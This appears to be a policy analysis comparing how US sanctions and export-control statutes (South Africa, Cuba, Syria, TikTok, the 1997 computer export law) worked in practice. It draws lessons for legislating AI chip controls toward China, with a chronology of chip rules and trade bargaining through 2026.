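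The ANC disagreed. It argued that violence, which it blamed on the government, had made free political activity impossible, and that more than 800 political prisoners were still in jail (Los Angeles Times, *S. Africa Hails Move as Big Step to Acceptance*, 1991). Sojourners' *South Africa* reported that a South African human rights commission had counted at least 850 in late June. Bush told reporters that there were none "under our definition" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library 1991). Both sides could defend their figures, because the act referred to people persecuted for their beliefs, while the ANC also counted members convicted of violence in the struggle against apartheid. Congress had appointed no one but the president to settle the question.

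Bush had opposed the sanctions from the start, and he now said the law gave him "no flexibility". This was only partly true, since he had chosen the definition. Ronald Dellums, a Democratic congressman who had campaigned for sanctions, complained that Bush was taking "a very strict and narrow definition of his role", in the words of the Los Angeles Times (1991). But the narrow reading also protected de Klerk. Many anti-apartheid leaders wanted to keep the sanctions until black South Africans could vote, which the act did not require. De Klerk thanked Bush for resisting "pressure to shift the goal post".

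Relief came within weeks of the last repeal, whereas Russia waited 18 years for release from Jackson-Vanik. But the United States still opposed International Monetary Fund loans to South Africa, and 28 states and 92 cities kept their own sanctions. Only about 100 of the 300 American companies present in 1986 remained. Congress repealed what was left of the act in November 1993.

The South African case is better evidence about promises than about threats. Bush could not say the sanctions had no effect, but he gave de Klerk most of the credit. American exports to South Africa had grown by about 30% a year since 1985. Foreign banks' refusal to lend probably hurt the economy more than the act did, and the banks had begun to pull out before it passed.

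### Cuba: conditions that require a new government

President Clinton had opposed parts of the Helms-Burton bill on Cuba, which had stalled in Congress. On 24 February 1996 Cuban fighter jets shot down two civilian planes flown by a Miami exile group, killing four men. Clinton signed the bill on 12 March, in an election year when he hoped to win Florida.

The act froze the trade embargo "as in effect on March 1, 1996". Under the U.S. Code, the president may suspend it only after finding that Cuba has a transition government. That government must have legalised all political activity, released all political prisoners, dissolved the state security department and promised supervised elections within 18 months. It may not include Fidel or Raúl Castro. To end the embargo permanently, the president must find that a democratically elected government is in power and has made progress in returning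 confiscated American property or compensating its owners.

De Klerk could get sanctions relief while still in office, but Cuba's leaders would have to give up power before the United States offered them anything. Offering more relief would not help, because they would no longer be in office to benefit from it.

The act also lacks the usual waiver. Alpert (2026), a former State Department lawyer writing in *Congress*, calls the omission rare among sanctions programmes. Clinton objected in his signing statement to the act's "overly rigid constraints". But the regulations that Congress froze included the Treasury's power to license exceptions, which gave later presidents some room. Barack Obama made the most use of that room after he announced in December 2014 that he would restore relations with Cuba.

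| Area | What Obama changed, 2014–16 | What the statutes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | He reopened the embassy and took Cuba off the list of state sponsors of terrorism | Nothing |
| Travel | He restored regular flights and let individuals make educational trips without a specific licence | Tourism, which a law of 2000 bans |
| Money | He allowed larger remittances and let payments between third countries and Cuba pass through US banks | American financing for most farm exports |
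| Trade | He allowed some investment in Cuba's private businesses | General trade, including trade by American companies' foreign subsidiaries |

Cuba released an American contractor and 53 political prisoners around the time of the announcement but did not change its political system. According to Alpert, Obama acknowledged in his October 2016 directive on Cuba how much the statutes limited him. The partial relief did not last. Trump ended the individual educational trips in 2017 and returned Cuba to the terrorism list in January 2021. Joe Biden removed Cuba from the list four years later, days before leaving office, and Trump reversed that on his first day back.

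Title III of the act also exposed companies to lawsuits even when they had the president's approval. It lets Americans sue anyone who profits from property that Cuba confiscated from them. After objections from Europe and Canada, successive presidents used a power in the act to suspend these suits until 2019. Havana Docks, an American company whose piers Cuba had confiscated, then sued four cruise lines that had used them. A federal judge ruled in 2022 that the cruise lines' Treasury licences did not protect them because the trips were tourism, and awarded Havana Docks more than $400 million. An appeals court overturned the awards on other grounds, and the Supreme Court heard that case and another on Title III in February 2026, as LatinNews' *CUBA* (2026) reported.

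Trump has increased the pressure without needing Congress. In January he declared an emergency over Cuba and threatened tariffs on countries that sent it oil, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy Toward Cuba* (2026). The island had three national blackouts in March (Council on Foreign Relations, *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained*). Trump also said he had offered Havana a deal, but Chatham House's *How far will Trump push Cuba?* (2026) pointed out that the statutes limit what he can guarantee, and that replacing one leader, as the United States had just done in Venezuela, would not meet their requirements.

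The sanctions on Venezuela rest on executive orders, so Trump could ease them soon after American forces seized Nicolás Maduro. Alpert thinks this relief encouraged Venezuela to release political prisoners, and she wants Congress to let the president waive sanctions on Cuba too. Fear caused by the military operation probably influenced the Venezuelan government at least as much as the relief did. Still, the United States could offer Venezuela sanctions relief that it could not legally offer Cuba.

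Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that the law requires a political transition before the embargo can end. Robert Muse, a sanctions lawyer, replied that the president could simply declare the embargo over, according to Belly of the Beast's *Rubio*. Muse's view is hard to reconcile with the law's text, but someone would have to persuade a court of that. By the end of June, Cuba's foreign minister described talks with the US as stalled, although Cuba had recently approved free-market reforms (ABC News, *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill*, 2026).

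Cuban-American voters have defended the embargo for decades, and few American companies lose enough from it to fight it. Farm exporters did fight it, and in 2000 they won a law that let them sell food to Cuba but also banned tourism there. Democrats have bills to repeal the embargo and will control Congress from January 2027, but they would still have to overcome a possible veto, as Castillo (2026) notes in *U.S. Congressional Agenda 2027*.

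### Syria: renewed after the target had gone

The Caesar Syria Civilian Protection Act of 2019 was named after "Caesar", the code name of a photographer who smuggled out pictures of people tortured to death in Bashar al-Assad's prisons. It threatened sanctions against foreign companies that did significant business with Assad's government or helped rebuild the areas he controlled. Congress set the law to expire after five years, in December 2024.

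When Assad fled on 8 December 2024, House and Senate negotiators had already put an extension of the Caesar Act sanctions to 2029 into their draft of the annual defence act (Congressional Research Service). Both chambers passed the act within the next ten days, and Biden signed it on 23 December (L'Orient Today). The old law had lapsed in the meantime (The New Arab, *Syria Caesar Act temporarily 'ceased to be in effect'*, 2024). Without new legislation, the sanctions would have ended automatically, but Congress would have had to reopen a huge defence bill to remove the extension.

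Some members also had reason to keep the law, because the sanctions gave Washington leverage over Syria's new leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa. He had commanded a group that the United States listed as a terrorist organisation, and it was unclear how he would govern.

The act allowed two kinds of relief, each for 180 days at a time. According to Just Security, the secretary of state could waive the sanctions by certifying that this served national security, or suspend them by certifying that Syria had met seven factual conditions. Trump announced in May 2025 that he would lift sanctions on Syria, and Rubio issued the first waiver ten days later, more than five months after Assad fell. The House Republican Policy Committee counted two waivers before Congress repealed the act. Trump signed the repeal on 18 December 2025 as part of the next defence act, just over a year after Assad fled.

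The delay hurt Syria, though it is hard to say how much. In February 2025 Reuters reported that Qatar was withholding money for Syrian state salaries because it was unsure whether the payments would break US sanctions. Washington cleared them in May, at $29 million a month. In December, as Congress moved to repeal the act, the sanctions were still "hampering Syria's economy", according to The New Arab's *US Congress moves to repeal Syria’s Caesar Act in 2026* (2025). The World Bank has estimated the cost of rebuilding at about $216 billion, and a 180-day waiver gives little assurance to anyone financing a power station. Al-Sharaa welcomed the repeal as permanent relief that would let investment return, according to The National's *Syria welcomes repeal of sweeping US sanctions* (2025).

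Investors also stayed away because of other US sanctions on Syria, the sectarian killings of hundreds of civilians in March and July 2025, and the long isolation of Syrian banks. The Caesar Act probably accounts for more of the delay after June 2025 than before, because Trump revoked most of the executive sanctions that month and left the statute as the largest remaining obstacle.

Congress repealed this law much faster than it released countries from Jackson-Vanik. Syrian American groups lobbied for months (The Washington Times, 2025), and the White House publicly asked for repeal. Some lawmakers wanted to keep the sanctions and tie relief to benchmarks (Jewish Insider), but they settled for reports every 180 days for four years (U.S. Congress). If Syria falls short for a year, the president may impose sanctions on individuals, a power he already had.

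### TikTok: a law the president would not enforce

Congress passed the TikTok law in April 2024 as part of a foreign aid package, which the Senate approved 79 to 18. ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, had 270 days to sell its American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept supporting the app would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user, which could in theory total $850 billion for its 170 million American users. The president could extend the deadline once, by at most 90 days, if he certified that a buyer was making significant progress under binding agreements.

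Federal judges blocked Trump's 2020 executive order banning TikTok because IEEPA does not let a president restrict the exchange of information. TikTok also challenged the 2024 statute, but the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline.

TikTok stopped working for American users on the night of 18 January 2025 and returned the next day, after Trump promised to protect the companies that served it. On 20 January, his first day in office, he ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He could not use the extension the law allowed because there was no binding agreement with a buyer. He signed four more orders that year, and the last ran into January 2026.

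Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their stores until 13 February. They restored it after Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to assure them that they were not breaking the law. In her letters, which a software engineer obtained through a freedom of information request, she argued that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs. She also claimed to permanently waive any penalties the companies might owe. A later attorney general could dispute that, since the government generally has five years to sue for civil penalties. Senator Tom Cotton, who had warned Iran about revocable promises in 2015, warned the companies that they could face ruinous liability, but they accepted the risk.

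To sue, someone needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy. TikTok and its users had it when they challenged the ban, because enforcement would have shut the app. Hardly anyone had it when the president declined to enforce:

- **The attorney general** was the only person the act allowed to seek penalties, and she worked for Trump.
- **Members of Congress** generally cannot sue because a president ignores a law they voted for. The Supreme Court made that very difficult in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997).
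- **State governments** faced a 2023 ruling that Texas and Louisiana could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants.
- **Rival apps** had the best case, because TikTok took advertising money from them. But courts presume that a decision not to enforce a law is beyond their review, and the rivals had reasons not to quarrel with Trump. One of them, YouTube, belongs to Google, which needed the protection of Bondi's letters.

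Congress as a whole could have objected, but many members did not want to take a popular app away from voters. Trump credited TikTok with helping him with young voters in 2024, and a major investor in ByteDance was one of the Republican Party's largest donors.

The sale of TikTok became part of the trade talks with China, whose export rules on algorithms gave it a veto. A deal was close in April 2025 until Trump announced steep tariffs and Beijing withheld its approval. Trump said a small tariff cut would have secured that approval within minutes. The two governments agreed on a framework during trade negotiations in Madrid that September, and the sale closed on 22 January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new company, just under the law's 20% limit, and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the company. The law forbids any cooperation with the former owner in operating such an algorithm.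 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, questioned whether a licence could comply, but Trump had already certified that the deal met the law's requirements.

The law did lead to a concession, since Beijing had opposed any forced sale in 2023. Strict enforcement might have achieved less, because ByteDance had said it would rather close the American app than sell it. But Chinese officials had seen the president suspend a law that Congress had passed by a wide margin and the Supreme Court had upheld unanimously. If he would bargain over that law, they had little reason to think a statute on chips would keep him from bargaining over chips.

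### Why the endings differed

| | South Africa | Cuba | Syria | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way out | Five steps the government could take | A new government | Waivers and a sunset | A sale by a deadline |
| Strongest pressure at home | For sanctions until apartheid ended | For keeping the embargo | For repeal | Against a ban |
| What the president wanted | To end the sanctions | Usually to keep them | To end them | To keep the app running |
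| Who could sue | Nobody over the exit decision | Owners of confiscated property | Nobody over the waivers | The attorney general |
| Result | Lifted within weeks of the last repeal | Still in force after 30 years | Repealed after a year | Unenforced for a year, then a partial sale |

Clear exit conditions helped de Klerk because he could meet them and because Bush wanted to declare them met. A president who wanted to keep the sanctions could have cited the 850 prisoners as a reason. To make a promise of relief credible to China, Congress would need to set conditions that an outsider could check, such as inspectors' findings, and include a clause that ended the restriction without a presidential judgement.

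No president wanted to ease the Cuban embargo badly enough to defy the law openly, and no large industry pressed for relief. Nvidia would keep pressing for relief from a chip law, and Trump has already shown that he wants to sell chips, so such a law would resemble the TikTok law more than the Cuban embargo.

A president could get around a chip law by issuing licences the law forbids, or by promising not to punish companies that export without one. Opponents would struggle to stop the licences, because export rules are hard to challenge in court. Companies might be more cautious about relying on the promise, because violating export controls can be a crime. But Apple and Google accepted written assurances over TikTok even though their possible liability ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.

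Congress could give private parties a right to sue, as it did over Cuba. The cruise lines' case suggests that this deters companies more than the threat of enforcement by an attorney general, who may decide not to act. It would also limit what the president can offer in negotiations, since he could not promise Beijing that American plaintiffs would drop their cases. Under the Cuba law, even suspending the embargo would not end lawsuits that plaintiffs had already filed against the Cuban government.

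## An earlier law on computing power: US computer export thresholds, 1997 to 2006

A president does not have to defy a chip law if its thresholds go out of date first, as happened with an earlier law on computer exports. The defence act for fiscal 1998, enacted in November 1997, made American companies notify the government before exporting any computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to about 50 countries, including China and Russia. Within two years Apple was selling a personal computer that exceeded the threshold, and in 2002 President George W. Bush raised it to 190,000 MTOPS.

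### The tiers and the diversions

MTOPS measures a computer's theoretical speed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, followed these controls for years. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) explained that a higher score meant more raw speed but did not show how a machine would perform on a particular job.

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, describe the four tiers into which the Clinton administration sorted countries in 1996:

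| Tier | Examples | Rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | No licence needed |
| 2 | South America, South-East Asia, South Africa | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Sales practically banned |

In tier 3, the exporter decided whether a buyer was civilian. After the United States refused several computer sales for nuclear work, Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. American officials demanded them back, and after two years of talks Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese army weapons institute in Changsha without a licence.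 That computer went back to the United States in November.

Floyd Spence, a Republican committee chairman, wrote the response with Ronald Dellums, a Democrat who had campaigned for sanctions on South Africa. The version before Congress that autumn would have required the government's written approval before every sale, according to Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*. The final law let a sale go ahead unless an agency objected. Clinton signed it after twice threatening a veto, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

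The law's main provisions, which the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title reprints with later amendments, were these:

- If the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State Department or the arms control agency objected in writing within ten days of a notice, the exporter needed a licence.
- The president could raise the threshold after sending four committees a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover foreign supply of such computers, all their potential military uses and the effect on national security.
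- He could take a country off the list 120 days after reporting to Congress, but not a nuclear-weapon state outside NATO, which meant Russia and China.
- The Commerce Department had to inspect every exported computer above the threshold after delivery.

The law had no expiry date, no special procedure for a disapproval vote and no limit on how far the president could raise the threshold. China could therefore do nothing to get off the list, but a president could raise the threshold until the listing hardly mattered.

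### What the notices caught

GAO's Harold Johnson gave the first results at an October 1999 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Armed Services' *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000). Exporters had filed 938 notices in just over 13 months. The agencies let 828 sales proceed, demanded licence applications for 101 and returned nine notices as incomplete. Of the 101 applications, the government approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without action, which also blocked those sales. In total, the procedure stopped about 9% of the proposed exports.

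Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear proliferation, told the committee that the process had "performed brilliantly". It had blocked computers for the company that runs India's nuclear reactors and for the Harbin Institute of Technology, which he linked to China's missile programme. He also argued that the lost sales were tiny. The Indian order was worth $250,000 to a manufacturer whose new owner, Compaq, earned $31 billion a year.

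The Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) estimated that a notice took 52.5 minutes to complete, so all 938 would have taken the industry only about 820 hours. But that figure excludes the sales that companies never attempted. Dan Hoydysh, who spoke for the computer makers, said that many firms sold through distributors and could not meet the requirement to name the final buyer. He said Apple was forgoing sales of tens of thousands of machines in tier 3 countries that quarter.

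Officials had inspected only 104 of the 390 computers exported in fiscal 1998. Almost two-thirds of the rest were in China, which did not allow inspections until June 1998. China's agreement to allow them, seven months after the law passed, is the closest thing to a concession in this history, but it was a small one because Chinese officials decided when the inspections took place. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had about 700 checks outstanding. The law did not make further sales depend on completed inspections, so China lost little by delaying them.

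### How the threshold went stale

In July 1999 Clinton told Congress that he would raise the notice threshold to 6,500 MTOPS. During the 180-day waiting period, Apple released a personal computer rated at about 2,700 MTOPS and IBM announced a home computer above 2,000, both of which the law classed as high-performance computers. Hoydysh told the committee that some companies had begun to "dumb down" their products to stay under the limit. He added that the six-month wait was longer than many of the products stayed on sale.

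Hoydysh also said that the speed of common microprocessors had risen from about 500 to 1,700 MTOPS in a year. At that rate, processors become about 1.8 times as fast during a 180-day wait and about 1.2 times as fast during a 60-day wait. Clinton asked Congress to cut the wait to 30 days, and in October 2000 Congress cut it to 60. By then he had partly avoided the delay by announcing the next increase on 1 February 2000, as the increase to 6,500 MTOPS came into force.

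The table compares the notice threshold for tier 3 with the speed of a single mass-market processor. The processor speeds come from the hearing, McLoughlin and Fergusson, and GAO, and some are manufacturers' forecasts.

| Date | Notice threshold (MTOPS) | Fast ordinary processor (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2,000 | About 500 |
| October 1999 | 2,000 | 1,700 (Intel), 2,700 (Apple) |
| February 2000 | 6,500 | Just over 3,000 |
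| August 2000 | 12,500 | 3,000 to 4,000 |
| February 2001 | 28,000 | 6,100 |
| March 2001 | 85,000 | 6,100 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 6,500 |

The threshold was below the performance of ordinary personal computers for only a few months, around the end of 1999. Between 1998 and 2002 processors became about 13 times faster, while the threshold rose 95-fold because officials had begun basing it on servers, which contain many processors, instead of personal computers. The threshold of 28,000 allowed for eight-processor machines, and 190,000 allowed for machines with 32.

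By March 2001 the notice threshold had also risen to the level at which exporters needed a licence. Exporters above it had to apply for a licence anyway, so the ten-day notice procedure no longer applied to any exports. Two presidents had made a procedure created by Congress redundant without breaking the law.

### GAO's view of the president's reasons

GAO found each justification for these increases inadequate. GAO (1999) concluded that the July 1999 report did not fully meet the law's requirements. In February 2000, GAO noted that officials had justified the change by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the president's August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses of computers up to the new threshold, while a government-sponsored study listed 172.

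The increase to 190,000 MTOPS had the weakest basis. The administration told Congress that ten named manufacturers would sell 32-processor servers with Intel's Itanium chip in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing them. Officials had relied on what the industry told them. GAO also found that computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the US military's computing needs. Commercial demand was small. In 2001, companies applied for only 16 licences for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved all but one.

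The increase weakened the usual argument that foreign rivals would take the sales. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum in which governments coordinate export controls, still had a threshold of 28,000, so American companies could sell more freely than their competitors.

The industry's forecasts had been wrong before. Milhollin recalled that in 1995 it predicted 7,000-MTOPS computers would be widely available by 1997, which had still not happened by 1999. But the companies were right about personal computers in 1999. Congress needed to distinguish accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones, and the president's reports did not help it do so.

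The Commerce Department insisted that its reviews had been thorough. In 2006 the Defense Department said that listing every potential military use was impractical because there were too many and computers changed too fast. This may be true, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) pointed out that the administration had not asked Congress to drop the requirement. The administration had no need to ask, because the new threshold took effect after the waiting period even if the report was poor, unless Congress passed another law to stop it.

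### A unit of measurement fixed in law

A limit on single machines also failed to cover clusters, which buyers could build by linking several machines together. In December 2000, when computers above 28,000 MTOPS needed an export licence, GAO reported that engineers had built clusters of ordinary machines that reached about 70,000. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". Clusters were harder to run than to build, however, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match a purpose-built machine. The long-run trend favoured sceptics of the controls, with clusters making up 360 of the world's 500 fastest computers by November 2005.

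Even advocates of tough controls disliked MTOPS. Stephen Bryen, a former Pentagon official who wanted stricter limits on supercomputers, told the 1999 hearing that simply exempting machines with fewer than eight processors would solve the problem, and Hoydysh largely agreed. But the statute covered any digital computer above the threshold, so an agency could not safely exempt those machines by rule. Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO and two expert panels all recommended abandoning MTOPS.

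In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls but had to keep them because of the 1997 law. The Commerce Secretary told GAO in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would require changing the statute. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's computer provisions.

The executive branch then changed the measure anyway, without Congress amending the law. The Wassenaar governments agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and in February 2006 Bush sent Congress the kind of report the law required for an ordinary change of threshold. The new measure took effect on 24 April. The U.S. Code still refers to MTOPS. Exporters benefited from the change and had no reason to challenge it in court.

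MTOPS remained in use for more than five years after the experts had rejected it. The statute was probably not the only cause, since the Defense Department's search for an alternative had no deadline in 2002 and the new formula also needed other countries' agreement. But officials who believed that only Congress could act had a good reason not to hurry.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers, the high-precision kind that scientists use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) defines it as a machine's peak speed multiplied by 0.9 if the machine uses vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it does not. The result is in weighted teraflops (trillions of calculations a second). With the threshold at 0.75 weighted teraflops, a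 vector machine needed a licence if its peak speed was above about 0.83 teraflops, and an ordinary cluster needed one above 2.5.

The bureau's 2006 formula left out calculations on shorter numbers because they had inflated the scores of cheap processors. That exclusion suited nuclear weapons design at the time, but AI developers now do most of their work with short numbers. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and fewer than 10 trillion on 64-bit ones, so if Congress had written the formula into law, the measure would have left out most of what makes the chip valuable.

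The 1997 law never expired. The Bureau of Industry and Security was still citing it in 2016, when the president sent Congress another report to raise the threshold. In 2017, Trump delegated the reporting duty to the Commerce Secretary.

### The A800 and H800

The chip rules of October 2022 used a measure better suited to AI, now called total processing performance. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. But the rule restricted a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials wanted to control clusters as well as single chips, which the 1997 law had not done.

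Nvidia responded in about a month. In November 2022 it announced the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it did the same with the H800, a version of its much faster H100. Computer makers in 1999 had slowed their machines to stay under a limit on computing speed, but Nvidia slowed only the connection between chips. Developers could partly make up for the slower connection with clever software. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

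In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for data exchange, so both chips needed a licence. It also added a test for performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. Under the new rule, a data-centre chip with a density of 5.92 or more fell under the strictest controls even if its total processing performance was only 1,600. This was meant to stop manufacturers from selling powerful designs as many small chips. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits.

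The department could rewrite its rules at will, but it still took a year to close the gap. A statute modelled on the 1997 law would not have slowed it down, because that law set only a minimum and let the president impose stricter licensing at once. The law's waiting period mainly delayed relaxations. A chip statute would delay closing a loophole only if Congress also barred the department from setting stricter rules than the statute's.

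### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference between the computers covered by the earlier law and today's AI chips is how many firms can supply them. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the 1999 hearing that his staff had found 170 computer manufacturers, more than 120 of them outside the United States. Anyone with modest skills could also assemble a machine from parts on the open market. Far fewer firms make the most advanced AI chips, so a Chinese buyer who loses access to Nvidia's best chips has much less choice than a buyer who could not get an Apple computer in 1999. A somewhat outdated limit therefore sends fewer customers to foreign rivals.

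AI chips may also outgrow a limit more slowly than processors did then. Total processing performance roughly tripled between the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, while the processors Hoydysh described more than tripled in speed in a single year. A fixed limit would still become outdated during the life of most statutes. The limit on AI chips has already affected consumer goods, as the 1997 limit did. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a total processing performance of about 5,300, and the company made a slower version for China after the 2023 rule.

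Clustering also weakens today's export controls, but it doesn't make them pointless. Developers already train AI models on thousands of linked chips, so a buyer can replace good chips with a larger number of weaker ones. In 2025 the Chinese company Huawei began selling a system that links 384 of its own processors and outperforms an Nvidia system with 72 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's system uses roughly four times as much electricity. The clusters that defeated the MTOPS limit used personal computers, which manufacturers sold by the million and no government could ration. But China's clusters need advanced processors, which its factories struggle to produce.

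## Chip controls as a bargaining tool under presidential control, 2022 to 2026

The 1997 computer law at least made a president wait before loosening the limit, but changes to the AI chip controls require no such wait. Joe Biden mostly tightened the controls and refused to bargain over them. Donald Trump has imposed, dropped, suspended and reimposed controls, and his officials have publicly described some as bargaining tools.

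### Biden's refusal to trade

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and it refused nearly all applications. It also restricted chipmaking tools and barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories. The department tightened the rules in October 2023, after Nvidia designed slower chips to fit under the limits, and again in December 2024.

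China complained to the WTO about the US chip controls in December 2022 and then began restricting mineral exports. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in chips and radar. It announced similar licences for graphite three days after the October 2023 rule. One day after the December 2024 rule, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The United States withdrew none of its controls in response. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, told reporters in Beijing in August 2023 that she would not negotiate over national security.

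Beijing still made access to chips a priority in its relations with the Biden administration and lobbied hard for more powerful hardware, according to Khawam. Chinese officials might not have bothered if they had been sure the controls would never change, though they had little to lose by asking.

The chip controls held under Biden even though no statute fixed them in place. They were as easy to rewrite in 2023 as they are now, but Biden wanted them more than anything China was offering. This suggests that a restriction can be firm without a statute, but only while the president who wants it is in office.

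In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued its last large chip rule, the AI diffusion rule, which extended controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could not buy at all, and most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over three years. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced it was withdrawing the rule. Officials said the rule would stifle innovation and insult dozens of friendly countries. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day securing investment pledges, and Nvidia announced a large sale of chips to a Saudi company.

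### What Trump gave up and what he received

| Control | Tightened | Relaxed | What Washington received | What China was doing | Did officials call it negotiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule | January 2025 | May 2025 | Nothing from China | Nothing tied to the rule | No, they called it a bad rule |
| Chip-design software | May 2025 | July 2025 | Faster rare earth licences | Holding back magnets | Yes, as part of a trade deal |
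| Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025 | July 2025 | A promised 15% of sales and, by one official's account, magnets | Holding back magnets | They denied it in June and said so in July |
| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | November 2025, by suspension | A pause in mineral controls, soybean purchases, an end to probes of US chip firms | Threatening wide rare earth controls | Yes, in the published terms |
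| Nvidia's H200 chip | October 2023 | December 2025 | 25% of sales | Nothing tied to the chip in public | Trump announced the terms himself |

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, a chip with reduced performance, to China, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. Five days earlier, China had responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earth metals and the magnets that contain them. China makes about 90% of these magnets, which carmakers need for motors, and by late May a shortage had stopped a Ford plant in Chicago. The US accused China of delaying the licences and cut off sales of chip-design software. Negotiators settled the disputes over magnets and software in London in June. The software sales resumed in early July, and less than two weeks later Nvidia announced that it would get its H20 licences.

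Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in June that the United States had not exchanged chips for rare earths. After the administration reversed its ban on the H20, he called it a "negotiating chip" used in talks with China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had put it in the trade deal with the magnets. If Lutnick was right, each side undid a restriction it had imposed in April, the United States on the H20 and China on magnets, so both were roughly where they had been in March.

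In August 2025 Trump confirmed a new condition, that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control act forbids fees for licence applications. It also raised almost nothing. Chinese officials warned companies against buying Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the three months to October, on which the full 15% would have been $7.5 million.

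### The autumn truce

The affiliates rule extended export restrictions from blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of. It took effect on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025). Ten days later China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even traces of certain Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, and he and Xi agreed on a truce when they met in South Korea on 30 October.

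The published terms are unusually detailed. According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year and took ten percentage points off its tariffs. China undertook to:

- suspend the October rare earth controls
- issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite
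- end its investigations of American chip companies
- buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

Much of this restored what the United States had recently lost. China had bought about 27 million tonnes of American soybeans in 2024, and China's October controls were only three weeks old. The mineral licences were a larger gain, because they eased restrictions China had imposed since 2023 in retaliation for Biden's chip controls, which stayed in place. Trump obtained the licences partly by suspending a rule that had been in force for six weeks, and this is the best evidence that a president can use export controls to win concessions.

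But the affiliates rule may have provoked China's October controls, which Washington then made concessions to have suspended. The breadth of the controls suggests that Chinese officials began preparing them before the rule was issued ten days earlier, but the rule gave them an occasion to impose them.

Nearly everything in the truce was reversible. Each government suspended measures that it could bring back, and Beijing could stop issuing mineral licences or buying soybeans at any time. This fits the prediction that governments concede less in exchange for relief that a president can revoke alone. Firstpost reported that Trump expected to renegotiate every year. In September 2026 the two sides extended the truce only to 10 January 2027.

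### The H200 and the 2026 licences

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and that Xi had responded positively. Beijing had turned away the H20 months earlier. The H200 has a total processing performance of 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's 2,368.

The announcement included no Chinese concession. The US government was instead to be paid from the trade itself, at the 25% rate Trump had settled on with Nvidia. It collects the money as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. An import duty avoids the ban on export taxes, although critics question its legality too. Beijing may have conceded something in private, since Reuters later described the arrangement as negotiated by the two governments.

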